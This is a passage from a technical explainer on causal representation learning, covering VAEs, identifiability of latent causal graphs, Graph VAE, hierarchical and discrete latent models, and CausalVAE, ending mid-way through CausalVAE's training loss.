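# Learning causal graphs over latent variables in deep generative models, and separating causal mechanisms

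## Latent variables, causal graphs and what data can reveal about them

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal relations among them, from raw data such as images or gene measurements. It combines two older subjects, deep generative models and causal discovery. Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new data resembling a training set. Causal discovery is the statistical study of how to infer causes and effects from data. It normally starts from variables that are already defined and measured, such as altitude and temperature, but an image doesn't come with such variables. Changing one pixel is not a meaningful experiment, and the quantities that are causally related, such as a lamp's position and a shadow's length, show up only through their joint effect on thousands of pixels. Schölkopf,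 Locatello and colleagues (2021) called the discovery of such high-level variables a central problem for artificial intelligence and causality in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model assumes helps generate the observed data. The latent variables are usually written z and the data x. A function f, called the decoder or mixing function, maps z to x, so that x = f(z), perhaps with some measurement noise added. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives an example from genomics. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt chosen genes and then record the activity of many genes in single cells. The latent variables would be gene programmes, which are groups of genes that act together, and the causal graph would show which programmes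 drive which others.

Moran and Aragam also distinguish the goal of generation, which is to match the distribution of x well enough to draw realistic samples, from the goal of understanding, which is to recover z, f and the causal graph. Image generators have improved greatly without anybody knowing what their internal variables stand for, so good samples are weak evidence that a model has found the right variables.

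### The variational autoencoder

Many systems that learn a latent causal graph build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The model generates each data point x in two steps. It first draws a latent vector z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which in the standard version is a Gaussian with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws x from the distribution p(x | z). A neural network called the decoder computes the parameters of p(x | z) from z.

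Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood requires p(x), the probability of a data point averaged over every z that could have produced it. With a neural network as decoder, nobody can compute that average exactly. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder, which takes x and returns a distribution q(z | x) over the latent values that might lie behind it. For any choice of q,

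log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is never negative. The remaining term is thus a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

log p(x) ≥ ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

with the expectation E taken over z drawn from q(z | x). The expectation is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from its code. The KL term is a penalty on codes that stray from the prior. Training raises the ELBO by adjusting both networks at once. To let gradients pass through the random draw of z, Kingma and Welling write the draw as the encoder's mean plus its standard deviation times a fresh standard Gaussian number.

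Neither term of the ELBO refers to the true latent variables. Maximizing the ELBO favors a good fit to the distribution of x, and under the standard prior the coordinates of z are independent. A natural way to add causal structure is to replace that prior with one built from a causal graph.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow here means direct causation, and the variables with arrows into z2 are the parents of z2. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable:

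zi = fi( parents of zi, ei )

Each ei is exogenous noise, a random input that appears only in its own equation. We assume the noises are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. Since the graph has no loops, we can compute the variables from the noises one at a time, causes before effects.

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion:

z1 = e1

z2 = 2 z1 + e2

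with e1 and e2 independent Gaussians of mean 0 and variance 1. One may think of z1 as the brightness of a lamp and z2 as the reading of a light meter beside it, both measured from their averages. The graph is z1 → z2.

An intervention is an outside change to one or more of the equations. It is perfect if it cuts the variable off from its causes, as when somebody unplugs the meter's sensor and feeds the meter random numbers. It is soft if it only alters the mechanism. For example, a less sensitive meter might follow z2 = 0.5 z1 + e2. Schölkopf and colleagues use both "hard" and "perfect" for fixing a variable at a constant. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "hard" only for fixing a variable at a constant, and lets a perfect intervention leave the variable random as long as it no longer depends on its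 parents. This wider sense of "perfect" is the useful one here.

### One distribution, two directions

Suppose for the moment that somebody could observe z1 and z2 directly. In the example z1 has variance 1, z2 has variance 2² + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 2. Now turn the arrow round. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the general formula for the coefficient of the reversed regression, and with these numbers it comes to 2/5. The reversed model is

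z2 = noise of variance 5

z1 = 0.4 z2 + noise of variance 0.2

This model gives z1 a variance of 0.16 × 5 + 0.2 = 1 and a covariance with z2 of 0.4 × 5 = 2. Both models are Gaussian with mean 0, and such a distribution is completely determined by its variances and covariances, so the two models define the same distribution and a larger sample would not help distinguish them.

The two models predict different effects of interventions. If somebody forces the meter to read 5, the lamp's average brightness stays at 0 in the original model but rises to 2 in the reversed one. If somebody sets the lamp to 1, the meter's average reading is 2 in the original model and 0 in the reversed one.

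With three or more variables, observation alone sometimes fixes part of the graph. Two independent causes of the same effect produce a distinctive pattern, because they become dependent among cases where the effect is the same. *D'ya like DAGs?* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021) explains that a chain of three variables, the same chain reversed, and a fork with the middle variable as common cause all imply the same conditional independences, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Ni works out the practical consequence for a Gaussian chain with coefficients b and c: the effect of the first variable on the last is bc under one of the three graphs and zero under the other two.

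Further assumptions can settle the direction. One is that the noises are not Gaussian. Regressing z1 on z2 in the example leaves the remainder z1 − 0.4 z2 = 0.2 e1 − 0.4 e2. This is uncorrelated with z2 = 2 e1 + e2, but both sums contain the same two noises, and by a classical theorem they can be fully independent only if both noises are Gaussian. Otherwise the reversed model, which needs noise independent of z2, does not fit. Another assumption is that all noises have equal variance, which holds in the original model (1 and 1) but not in the reversed one (5 and 0.2). Ni warns that this assumption depends on the units of measurement, since rescaling a variable changes its noise variance but not the graph. This objection is decisive for latent variables, because they have no units until a model assigns them.

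### Independent mechanisms

The distribution that a structural causal model produces factorises into one conditional distribution per variable:

p(z1, …, zn) = p(z1 | parents of z1) × … × p(zn | parents of zn)

Each factor is a causal mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. Many other factorisations are mathematically valid. The example can be written as p(z1) p(z2 | z1) or p(z2) p(z1 | z2), but only the factorisation that follows the arrow has the mechanisms of the lamp and the meter as its factors.

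According to Schölkopf and colleagues, the principle of independent causal mechanisms sets the causal choice apart. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, while the distribution of altitude given temperature is not stable in this way.

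The lamp and meter example shows this numerically. Suppose someone installs a more variable lamp, which raises the variance of e1 from 1 to 4. In the causal factorisation, only p(z1) changes, becoming wider, and z2 is still 2 z1 plus noise of variance 1. In the reversed factorisation, the variance of z2 rises from 5 to 17, the coefficient from 0.4 to about 0.47, and the variance of the leftover noise from 0.2 to about 0.24. Someone who saw both datasets and believed that only one mechanism had changed between them would have a reason to prefer z1 → z2 that neither dataset provides alone.

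That belief is an extra assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues state it as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the causal factors. It can fail in a particular case. For example, moving a whole laboratory could change the lamp and the meter together. Independent mechanisms can also produce dependent variables, such as z1 and z2 in the example, which have a correlation of about 0.89. Methods that use several datasets to find a latent graph rely on the principle, as does a separate family of methods in which networks compete for data until each represents one mechanism.

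### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Whether any of this can succeed depends on identifiability. In Ni's definition, a target, such as a graph or a causal effect, is identified if all models in the class under consideration that produce the same observed distribution also have the same value of the target. The definition is relative to the class of models, so the direction of the arrow in the example is identified among linear Gaussian models with equal noise variances, but not among all linear Gaussian models.

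Latent variables cannot be recovered exactly, because a set of pictures does not determine which variable should come first or whether brightness should run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A theorem therefore guarantees recovery only up to an equivalence class, which means that a stated set of changes may remain. Suppose that a picture is generated from true variables z and that an encoder maps it to learned coordinates ẑ. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines three standard classes according to the map from z to ẑ.

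| Class | Learned coordinates | Allowed change in the two-variable example | What happens to the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | ẑ = P D z, where P reorders and D rescales | (3 z2, z1) | It survives, with a different coefficient |
| Elementwise nonlinear | each ẑj is a smooth invertible function of one true variable | (z1, sinh z2) | It survives, with a nonlinear equation |
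| Affine | ẑ = A z + b, with A any invertible matrix | (z1, z2 − 2 z1) | It vanishes, since these are the two noises |

When the true variables are recovered up to permutation and either rescaling or elementwise nonlinear maps, each learned coordinate depends on a single true variable, and the representation is disentangled. The graph can then be read from the learned coordinates, although the variables' original names and scales are lost. Affine recovery does not guarantee the correct graph, because some affine maps erase an arrow and others create one. It does preserve all the information in z, and a linear regression would recover the true variables if their values were supplied. Some theorems guarantee only recovery by blocks, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines as matching a group of learned coordinates to a group of true variables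 without separating the variables within the group.

Moran and Aragam distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the decoder and the distribution of z, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph. Neither implies the other. In the reversed-arrow case, causal identifiability failed even though z was fully known.

### How the decoder can absorb the graph

When z is hidden, the trouble goes deeper. The two equations of the example can be solved for z in terms of the noises:

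z = C e, where C has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1)

Every picture is then x = f(z) = f(C e). A second model could have latent variables u1 and u2 that are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and no arrow between them. Its decoder multiplies u by C and then applies f, so x = f(u1, 2 u1 + u2). Since u has the same distribution as e, this model produces every picture with the same probability as the causal model.

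In the lamp example, the rival model's latent variables are the brightness and the meter's error. Its decoder draws the meter by doubling the brightness and adding the error, so the doubling is now part of the decoder instead of the causal graph. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, give the same construction with a coefficient of 1, and describe the effect of z1 on z2 as "absorbed" by the decoder. They call this ambiguity transitivity and treat it as the main obstacle to identifying latent causal variables.

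The rival model can also have arrows. For example, let w2 = e2 and w1 = 7 w2 + e1, which gives an arrow of strength 7 from the second variable to the first. The decoder f(w1 − 7 w2, 2 w1 − 13 w2) returns the original pictures. An arrow of any strength, in either direction, can produce the same pictures if the decoder undoes the difference. Moran and Aragam make the general point that, for any invertible function m, f(z) equals f(m⁻¹(m(z))), so m(z) can serve as the latent variable and f combined with m⁻¹ as the decoder.

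This problem is worse than the reversed arrow. When z1 and z2 were observed, their correlation ruled out the graph with no arrow, but here that graph fits as well as any other. The remedies for the reversed arrow also fail here. Non-Gaussian noise determined the direction of the arrow between two observed variables, but z = C e holds for any noise distribution, so the alternative decoder still absorbs C.

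It follows that if a VAE's decoder is flexible enough, adding a graph to the prior cannot improve the best possible fit. If each model's encoder also matches its own p(z | x) exactly, the ELBO equals log p(x) for both models, and they score the same. Real encoders are less flexible. They commonly treat the coordinates of z as independent given x, which may suit one of two equivalent models better and give it a higher ELBO. That difference comes from the form of the network and is not evidence about causes.

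*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) had already shown the same problem for latent variables with no causal relations. It proves that when z has two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of z unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. For example, rotating Gaussian noises such as e1 and e2 by 45 degrees gives (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2, which are again independent with variance 1. For other distributions, one can stretch each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotate, and stretch back. A method given only x cannot distinguish the original model from the rotated one, so any representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them. The theorem covers only independent latent variables, but Locatello and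 colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. They note that similar impossibility results already existed for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of separating independent sources from a nonlinear mixture.

The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To test whether existing methods do this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six VAE-based methods, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No score computed without labels, including the ELBO, reliably identified the good runs. Settings chosen by their disentanglement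 score on one dataset and applied to another did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, not far above chance. Even when training produced good representations, identifying them required the true factors, so a published result that shows the best of many runs may have used labels to select it without counting them as input.

### Extra information, and how to read the scores

Excluding the rival models requires further assumptions or data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) presents causal structure as the way to choose among representations that fit equally well, but the rival decoder shows that assuming some causal graph is not enough if the decoder is unrestricted. Magliacane (2026), in the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, groups the options into restrictions on the model, paired views of the same system, interventions and time-ordered data. Methods that learn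 latent graphs from data without a time order mainly use five kinds of information.

Restrictions on the decoder limit what it can absorb. A common restriction requires each latent variable to have some observed features that depend on it alone. If certain pixels depend only on the meter reading, then in the rival model they depend on both the brightness and the error, so the rival breaks the rule. It is often doubtful that the pixels of real images obey such a rule.

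Labels are more direct. If people supply the brightness and the meter reading for some or all of the training images, training can tie each coordinate to a named quantity. However, someone must already know which variables matter.

Changing environments are datasets that share one decoder but are collected under different settings of the mechanisms. With the less sensitive meter, z2 = 0.5 z1 + e2, so the rival model's second latent variable, z2 − 2 z1, equals −1.5 z1 + e2. This variable is no longer independent of the first, so the two datasets together rule out the rival model without an arrow, which a single dataset could not do.

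Before-and-after pairs show the same scene before and after an intervention, with everything the intervention did not affect unchanged. Unpaired data consist of separate collections of pictures, some from the undisturbed system and some from the system after a change to one variable. Unpaired data are easier to collect, especially in biology, where measuring a cell often destroys it. However, Moran and Aragam report a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that recovering the graph in general requires at least one intervention on every latent variable, even with a linear decoder.

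Experiments usually test such methods on simulated data, where the true variables and graph are known, and four scores are common. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between true variables and learned coordinates under the best one-to-one matching, with a maximum of 1. R-squared is the share of the variation in the true variables that a regression can predict from all the learned coordinates together, so a linear regression can score perfectly on a representation that mixes the variables. DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) disentanglement measures how close each learned coordinate comes to being important for predicting only one true variable. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one, so 0 is perfect.

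## Learning a latent graph from unlabelled observations: Graph VAE and hierarchical models

The standard VAE gives its latent variables an independent prior, so there is no graph among them to learn. Researchers began to replace that prior because a model with dependencies among its latent variables can fit data better. Ladder VAEs arrange the latent variables in a chain, and fully connected VAEs include as many dependencies as possible without forming a loop. *Variational Autoencoders with Jointly Optimized Latent Dependency Structure* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Graph VAE, which learns the dependencies during training instead. It was an early system that learned the latent graph and the VAE's networks under a single objective, from unlabelled images alone.

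### Edge gates in Graph VAE

Graph VAE divides the latent vector into nodes, each a block of several coordinates. One experiment used five nodes of 16 coordinates each on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The root node, z5, follows a standard Gaussian. Arrows can run only from higher-numbered nodes to lower-numbered ones, so no loop can form and five nodes allow ten possible arrows. This fixed order still permits an acyclic graph of any shape, because the nodes have no meaning before training and one can always number the variables of such a graph so that causes come first. However, it sets the direction of every possible arrow in advance, without using any data.

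Each possible arrow has a gate c, which is 1 if the arrow is present and 0 if it is absent. To generate z2, the model takes the sampled values of z3, z4 and z5, multiplies each by its gate, and feeds the results to a small neural network that returns a mean and a variance for z2. A gate of 0 replaces the parent's value with zeros, so that parent has no direct influence on z2. The gates are the same for every image.

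Gradient training works by small adjustments, and a switch has none to offer. He and colleagues therefore give each gate a probability π of being 1 and train the probabilities. The objective is the average ELBO over random graphs:

E over c [ ELBO of the model with gates c ]

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so for fixed network weights the best choice of probabilities puts everything on the graph with the highest ELBO. To pass gradients through the random draw, the method uses a relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax, which for a single gate amounts to

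c = sigmoid( ( log π − log(1 − π) + g1 − g2 ) / τ )

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, g1 and g2 are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At a high temperature the gate takes intermediate values and responds smoothly to π. As τ approaches 0 the gate becomes a true switch that is 1 with probability π, but the gradient estimates become very noisy. Training starts at τ = 1 and lowers the temperature by 1% after each pass through the data.

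The encoder uses the same gates. For each node it has a top-down estimate, computed from the node's sampled parents, and a bottom-up estimate, computed from the image. It weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. If the two estimates have means m1 and m2 and variances v1 and v2, the combined estimate has

variance = 1 / (1/v1 + 1/v2)

mean = (m1/v1 + m2/v2) / (1/v1 + 1/v2)

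Suppose the parents give a mean of 0 with variance 1, and the image gives a mean of 3 with variance 0.5. The precisions are 1 and 2, so the combined estimate has variance 1/3 and mean 2, which is closer to the mean of the more certain estimate.

In theory, this encoder may be too restricted, because latent variables that are independent in the generative model can become dependent once the image is known. A fully connected encoder would avoid this restriction, but it did worse on MNIST, with a test log-likelihood of −83.40 when only the decoder had a learned graph, against −82.58 with shared gates. He et al. have no theoretical explanation for this.

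### Likelihood and causal structure

The main comparison was with VAEs whose latent graph was fixed in advance. All models had 80 latent coordinates. The figures below are mean test log-likelihoods over five runs, so values closer to zero are better. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Latent graph | MNIST (nats per image) | Omniglot (nats per image) | CIFAR-10 (bits per input dimension) |
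|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard VAE) | −87.30 | −109.62 | −6.37 |
| Chain (Ladder VAE) | −84.98 | −105.92 | −6.10 |
| Fully connected | −82.80 | −105.01 | −5.89 |
| Learned (Graph VAE) | −82.58 | −104.57 | −5.81 |

The learned graph had the best average on every dataset, but most of the gain came from allowing dependencies between the latent variables. On MNIST, the fully connected model improved on the standard VAE by 4.50 nats, and learning the graph added another 0.22. The standard deviations across runs were 0.15 for the fully connected model and 0.08 for Graph VAE. Training removed three of the ten possible arrows, and the resulting graph was stable across random seeds.

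It is surprising that the learned graph performs better, because the fully connected model can reproduce any Graph VAE by setting the weights on unnecessary arrows to zero. He and colleagues suspect that the learned graph makes optimisation easier. Closing a gate removes a whole dependency at once, whereas the fully connected model would have to change many weights in a coordinated way. He, Gong and colleagues had already noted in *Variational Latent Dependency Learning*, a 2018 workshop paper, that latent variable models are highly prone to local optima. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since the gates settled within about 200 passes through the data, while the network weights took more than ten times as long. If they are right, a missing arrow means that training went better without it, and is not evidence about whether one hidden quantity causes another.

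The likelihoods could not have supplied such evidence either, because an unrestricted decoder can absorb the dependencies the graph encodes. Stability across seeds is also weak evidence, because all the runs shared an architecture, a node order and a training procedure, which may favour the same member of a set of equivalent models every time. He et al. make no causal claim. They describe a dependency structure, and note that it need not correspond to meaning and that the objective does not encourage disentangling the latent factors.

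### Measurements that depend on one latent variable

To make the graph matter, a model has to restrict how the latent variables reach the data. The lamp and meter show why this works. Recall that z1 is the lamp's brightness, with variance 1, and that z2 = 2 z1 + e2 is the meter reading, with variance 5. Suppose that two sensors record the brightness and two cameras record the reading, each with an independent error:

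x1 = z1 + error, x2 = z1 + error

x3 = z2 + error, x4 = z2 + error

The covariance of x1 and x2 is then 1, that of x3 and x4 is 5, and that of any sensor with any camera is 2.

If each measurement can depend on only one latent variable, the earlier rival model is ruled out, because its decoder computes the reading from both the brightness and the meter's error. No other pair of independent latent variables can explain the data either, because a measurement of one would be uncorrelated with a measurement of the other, and here every pair of measurements is correlated. The remaining alternative is a single latent variable behind all four measurements. This would require cov(x1, x2) × cov(x3, x4) to equal cov(x1, x3) × cov(x2, x4), but the first product is 5 and the second is 4. The data therefore require two latent variables that depend on each other, and the decoder cannot produce the same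 covariances from independent ones.

The covariances also show which measurements belong together. All four covariances between {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} are 2. This block of covariances has rank 1, meaning its rows are multiples of one another, because the dependence between the groups can pass through a single latent variable. The block between {x1, x3} and {x2, x4} has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) and therefore rank 2, because both latent variables link these groups.

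A variable with only one parent is a pure child of that parent. Pure children prevent the decoder from absorbing the edge between z1 and z2, but they do not determine its direction. The model with the edge reversed gives the same covariances, and so does a suitable model in which a third latent variable causes both z1 and z2.

### Latent variables in layers

*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) extends the rank argument to nonlinear equations. The latent variables form layers, and each layer causes the next, down to the measured variables, which cause nothing. A binary adjacency matrix M records the graph, with Mik = 1 if latent variable i is a direct cause of variable k. The goal is to recover M up to the numbering of the latent variables. The theorem does not guarantee recovery of their values or the functions that connect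 them.

The class consists of graphs in which every latent variable has at least two pure children, which may themselves be latent, and in which all paths from a given latent variable down to the measured variables have the same length. A variable may have several parents, so the graph need not be a tree.

The condition on path lengths excludes the lamp and meter example, because the brightness reaches x1 in one step but x3 in two, through the meter reading. To fit the same covariances, a layered model would need a third latent variable above z1 and z2, with an arrow to each. The layered model therefore assumes the direction of the arrows, and if that assumption is false, the method can return the wrong graph however much data it has.

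The theorem also assumes faithfulness, meaning that low ranks arise from the graph and not from a coincidence among the parameters. Its smoothness condition requires more than differentiable functions. It must also be possible to summarize everything a group of measurements reveals about a set of latent variables in as many numbers as the set has variables. In a linear Gaussian model, the conditional mean of z is such a summary. In a nonlinear model, the measurements may also affect the uncertainty about z, and the summary could then need more numbers. The summary requirement is still weaker than that of an earlier method by Kong and colleagues, which assumed that the measurements determine the latent variables and noises exactly.

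Under these conditions, Prashant and colleagues relate the graph to the function that gives the expected value of one group of measurements, y, for each value of another group, x. They prove that the rank of this function's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, equals the size of the smallest set of latent variables that separates x from y in the graph, provided that this set is smaller than both groups. In the linear Gaussian case, the Jacobian has the same rank as the block of covariances between x and y, so the result generalises the calculation for the sensors and cameras.

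The method then uses the ranks to build the graph from the bottom up. Measurements are pure children of the same parent if one latent variable is enough to separate every subset of them from all the other measurements. For a measurement with several parents, the method takes a pure child of each candidate parent and checks whether adding the measurement to this group leaves the rank unchanged. The smallest set of candidates that passes is the set of parents. Once the lowest latent layer is known, its pure children can stand in for it, and the same steps recover the layer above.

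The training procedure relies on the graph being unique and does not compute any of these ranks. If only one permitted graph is compatible with the data distribution, a permitted model that matches the distribution must have the right graph. Prashant and colleagues fit a VAE whose encoder infers the exogenous noises instead of the latent variables. The noises are independent, so they can have a simple prior. The decoder then computes the variables layer by layer, and M determines which inputs each equation receives. M has entries only between neighbouring layers, so loops are impossible, and Gumbel-Softmax makes the entries trainable, as in Graph VAE.

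The structural condition enters the loss through a count of pure children. For latent variable i the count is

sum over k of [ Mik × product over j ≠ i of (1 − Mjk) ]

since a term equals 1 only if k is a child of i and of no other variable. Training penalises any latent variable that has children but fewer than two pure ones. Further penalties discourage unnecessary edges and dependence among the noises. A latent variable can lose all its children and drop out, so the method learns the number of latent variables as well, up to a maximum for each layer.

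Prashant and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from two kinds of graph, trees and graphs with several paths between variables, each with two kinds of nonlinear function. The method's average SHD was between 0.67 and 1.17 edges, while the best competing method in each setting averaged between 4.33 and 5.83. On ten further random graphs with 7 to 13 variables, it averaged 1.00, against 4.60 for the method of Kong and colleagues. One of the two function types has a kink, which violates the differentiability condition but apparently did little harm. However, all the graphs satisfied the structural conditions, so the tests did not measure how well the method works when real data violate them. The graphs were also small, partly because scoring requires trying every renumbering of the latent variables. The loss has many local optima, so each reported fit was the one with the lowest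 loss among ten random starts.

The image experiments depart further from the theorem's assumptions. For MNIST, Prashant and colleagues placed an ordinary convolutional decoder between the bottom layer of the graph and the pixels. The theorem needs measured variables at the bottom, but here the bottom layer consists of 49 learned features, and the decoder can mix them. The trained graph, with 62 latent variables, did not fully satisfy the pure-child condition either. Some of its parts are easy to interpret, although there is no true graph to compare them with. For example, changing one top-level variable makes a 9 appear, and two variables below it control the straight stroke and the loop of the digit.

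A second test measured how well the learned features carry over to new data. In the training images, 90% of red digits were 0s and 90% of green digits were 1s, and the test images reversed the colours. A simple classifier trained on Graph VAE's latent features reached 97.9% accuracy on the reversed images, against 53.6% for one trained on a standard VAE's features, which gave the same answer for every image. When all the test digits had one new colour, Graph VAE's average accuracy was slightly higher, 76.6% against 75.3%, with large variation between runs. A classifier can learn to ignore colour even if the arrows among its input features are wrong, so these accuracies are at best indirect evidence about the graph.

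### Discrete latent variables

In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026), the latent variables are binary and may form any acyclic graph, with no layers. A second graph, the measurement graph Q, shows which latent variables directly affect which measurements. The measurements can be continuous values, counts or yes-or-no answers. Each measurement has a score that depends on its own latent causes and their interactions, and this score determines its distribution.

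The absorption problem also arises with binary variables, but in a finite form. Let z1 say whether the lamp is on and z2 whether the meter reads high, and suppose that the two agree 80% of the time in either state of the lamp. Define w as 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise. Then w equals 1 with probability 0.2 whether the lamp is on or off, so z1 and w are independent, and a decoder can compute z2 from them. But two binary variables have only four joint states, which can be relabelled in just 24 ways, whereas continuous variables allow infinitely many changes of coordinates.

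Zhang and colleagues narrow these possibilities with two conditions on Q. First, it must be possible to assign each latent variable two measurements that depend on it, with no measurement assigned twice, and every latent variable must also affect at least one of the measurements left over. The assigned measurements may also depend on other latent variables, so pure children are not necessary. Second, no latent variable may affect all the measurements that another affects. The rival model for the lamp breaks this condition because z1 now influences the sensors and, through the decoder, the cameras, while w influences only the cameras.

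For two latent variables, the conditions reduce the 24 relabellings to eight, which swap the variables or exchange 0 and 1 within either of them. A monotonicity assumption then excludes the exchanges of 0 and 1. It requires a measurement's score to be higher when all its latent causes equal 1 than when any of them equals 0. Only the swap remains, so the latent variables are identified up to their numbering.

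The theorem also assumes that every combination of latent values has positive probability and that the independences among the latent variables are exactly those the graph implies. The guarantee is generic, meaning it can fail only on a set of parameter values with zero volume. A stricter theorem has no such exceptions, but it does require two pure measurements of each latent variable and further measurements that distinguish every pair of latent states. In both cases, the data determine the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence. With a third measurement of each variable, the binary lamp and meter would meet the conditions on Q, but the data would not determine the direction of the edge between them.

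Restricting latent variables to two values simplifies the mathematics. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) notes possible counterexamples to a key step of its proof when latent variables have more than two categories. Zhang and colleagues extend their generic theorem to ordered categories, but it then needs more measurements. Five binary latent variables need at least 11 measurements, and five with four categories each need at least 21.

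Estimation has three stages. The first fits the distribution of the latent variables and the measurement graph by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that favours a sparse Q. The second draws artificial latent data from the fitted distribution. The third applies greedy equivalence search, a standard causal discovery algorithm, to these data as if they were real observations. If the artificial sample is too large, the search will treat small errors in the fitted distribution as real dependences. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct equivalence class as the real sample grows, if the artificial sample grows more slowly than N log N, where N is the number of real observations.

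In simulations with five latent variables, Gaussian measurements and 10,000 observations, the method recovered the whole graph in every run, while an earlier method by Kivva and colleagues made about 22 errors. On a larger problem with 13 latent variables, 39 measurements and 7,000 observations, the average SHD on a graph of 81 edges was 1.0 for Gaussian measurements but about 14 for counts and for binary measurements. These totals include the edges of the measurement graph, which are the majority. In a chain of ten latent variables, only nine of the 57 edges were between latent variables, so even with a low total, the proportion of errors in the latent graph can be larger. The simulated designs also met the conditions of the stricter theorem, so they did not test the method under the weaker ones.

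Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on 10,000 synthetic images of a seesaw. Two balls on a tray make it more likely that a ball on the other side rises, and when it rises it usually reveals a fourth ball behind it. The method reduced each image to 256 black or white cells and recovered the true graph with all its arrows. Markov equivalence was no obstacle because the two tray balls are independent causes of the same event, which fixes every direction in this graph. However, the fourth ball is never visible when the one in front is down, so some combinations of latent values have probability zero. The theorem excludes such cases, so the result is encouraging but not guaranteed by the theorem.

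### How demanding the conditions are

The conditions are most plausible when people have designed the measurements. For example, an examiner can write a question that tests algebra and little else. Zhang and colleagues analysed the time that 620 American students spent on 29 items of TIMSS 2019, an international mathematics assessment. Its documentation lists the skills behind each item, so they could supply Q instead of learning it. The graph they found links knowing, applying and reasoning in a path, which agrees with educational expectations. However, they had no independent evidence about the true graph, and the sample was smaller than any in their main simulations.

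Ordinary images fit the conditions less well. The seesaw images have a sparse measurement graph because each ball appears in a few fixed places and the preprocessing removes everything else. If the brightness of the scene also varied and affected every pixel, its set of measurements would contain every other latent variable's set, and the condition on Q would fail. In the layered model, brightness would be a second parent of every pixel, so the other latent variables would have no pure children among the pixels. A moving camera would cause the same problems. The discrete method also requires the user to specify the number of latent variables in advance.

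## CausalVAE: learning the graph with labelled concepts

Labels can tie each coordinate to a named quantity, which offers a way round the conditions on pixels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) use such labels in *CausalVAE*, a VAE that learns a causal graph over named concepts. They describe the supervision as weak because nobody supplies the graph, but every training image needs a label for every concept.

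### From an image to its concepts and back

The encoder takes an image and returns an estimate of the noises e, one for each concept. The causal layer turns the noises into concepts through a matrix A, whose entry Aji is the strength of the arrow from zj to zi:

z = Aᵀz + e, and therefore z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ e

In the lamp example, the only nonzero entry of A is A12 = 2, so (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ is the earlier matrix C, with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). A picture with noises (1, 1) therefore has concepts (1, 3).

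Next, the mask layer rebuilds each concept from its parents:

zi = gi( Ai ∘ z ) + ei

Here Ai is column i of A, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and gi is a mildly nonlinear function. For the meter, A2 ∘ z = (2 z1, 0), so g2 receives only the brightness. Yang and colleagues found training more stable with a nonlinear gi than with a linear one. The decoder then generates the image from the rebuilt concepts. In practice, each concept is a block of coordinates, four for the synthetic images and 32 for photographs of faces.

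Interventions depend on the mask layer. The causal layer computes all the concepts from the noises at once, so overwriting z1 afterwards would leave z2 unchanged. Suppose we want to know how the picture with noises (1, 1) would look with the lamp at 0. We encode the picture, set z1 to 0 in both the mask layer's input and its output, and let the layer recompute the rest. The meter reading becomes 2 × 0 + 1 = 1, where the added 1 is the meter's error from the original picture, and the decoder draws the result. Forcing the meter to 0 instead leaves the lamp at 1, because A has no arrow from the meter to the lamp.

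One pass through the mask layer carries a change to a concept only as far as its direct children. In a chain of three concepts, if the first changed, the third would still depend on the old value of the second until a second pass.

### The training loss

Training minimises

L = −ELBO + α H(A) + β lu + γ lm

where, with u for the vector of labels,

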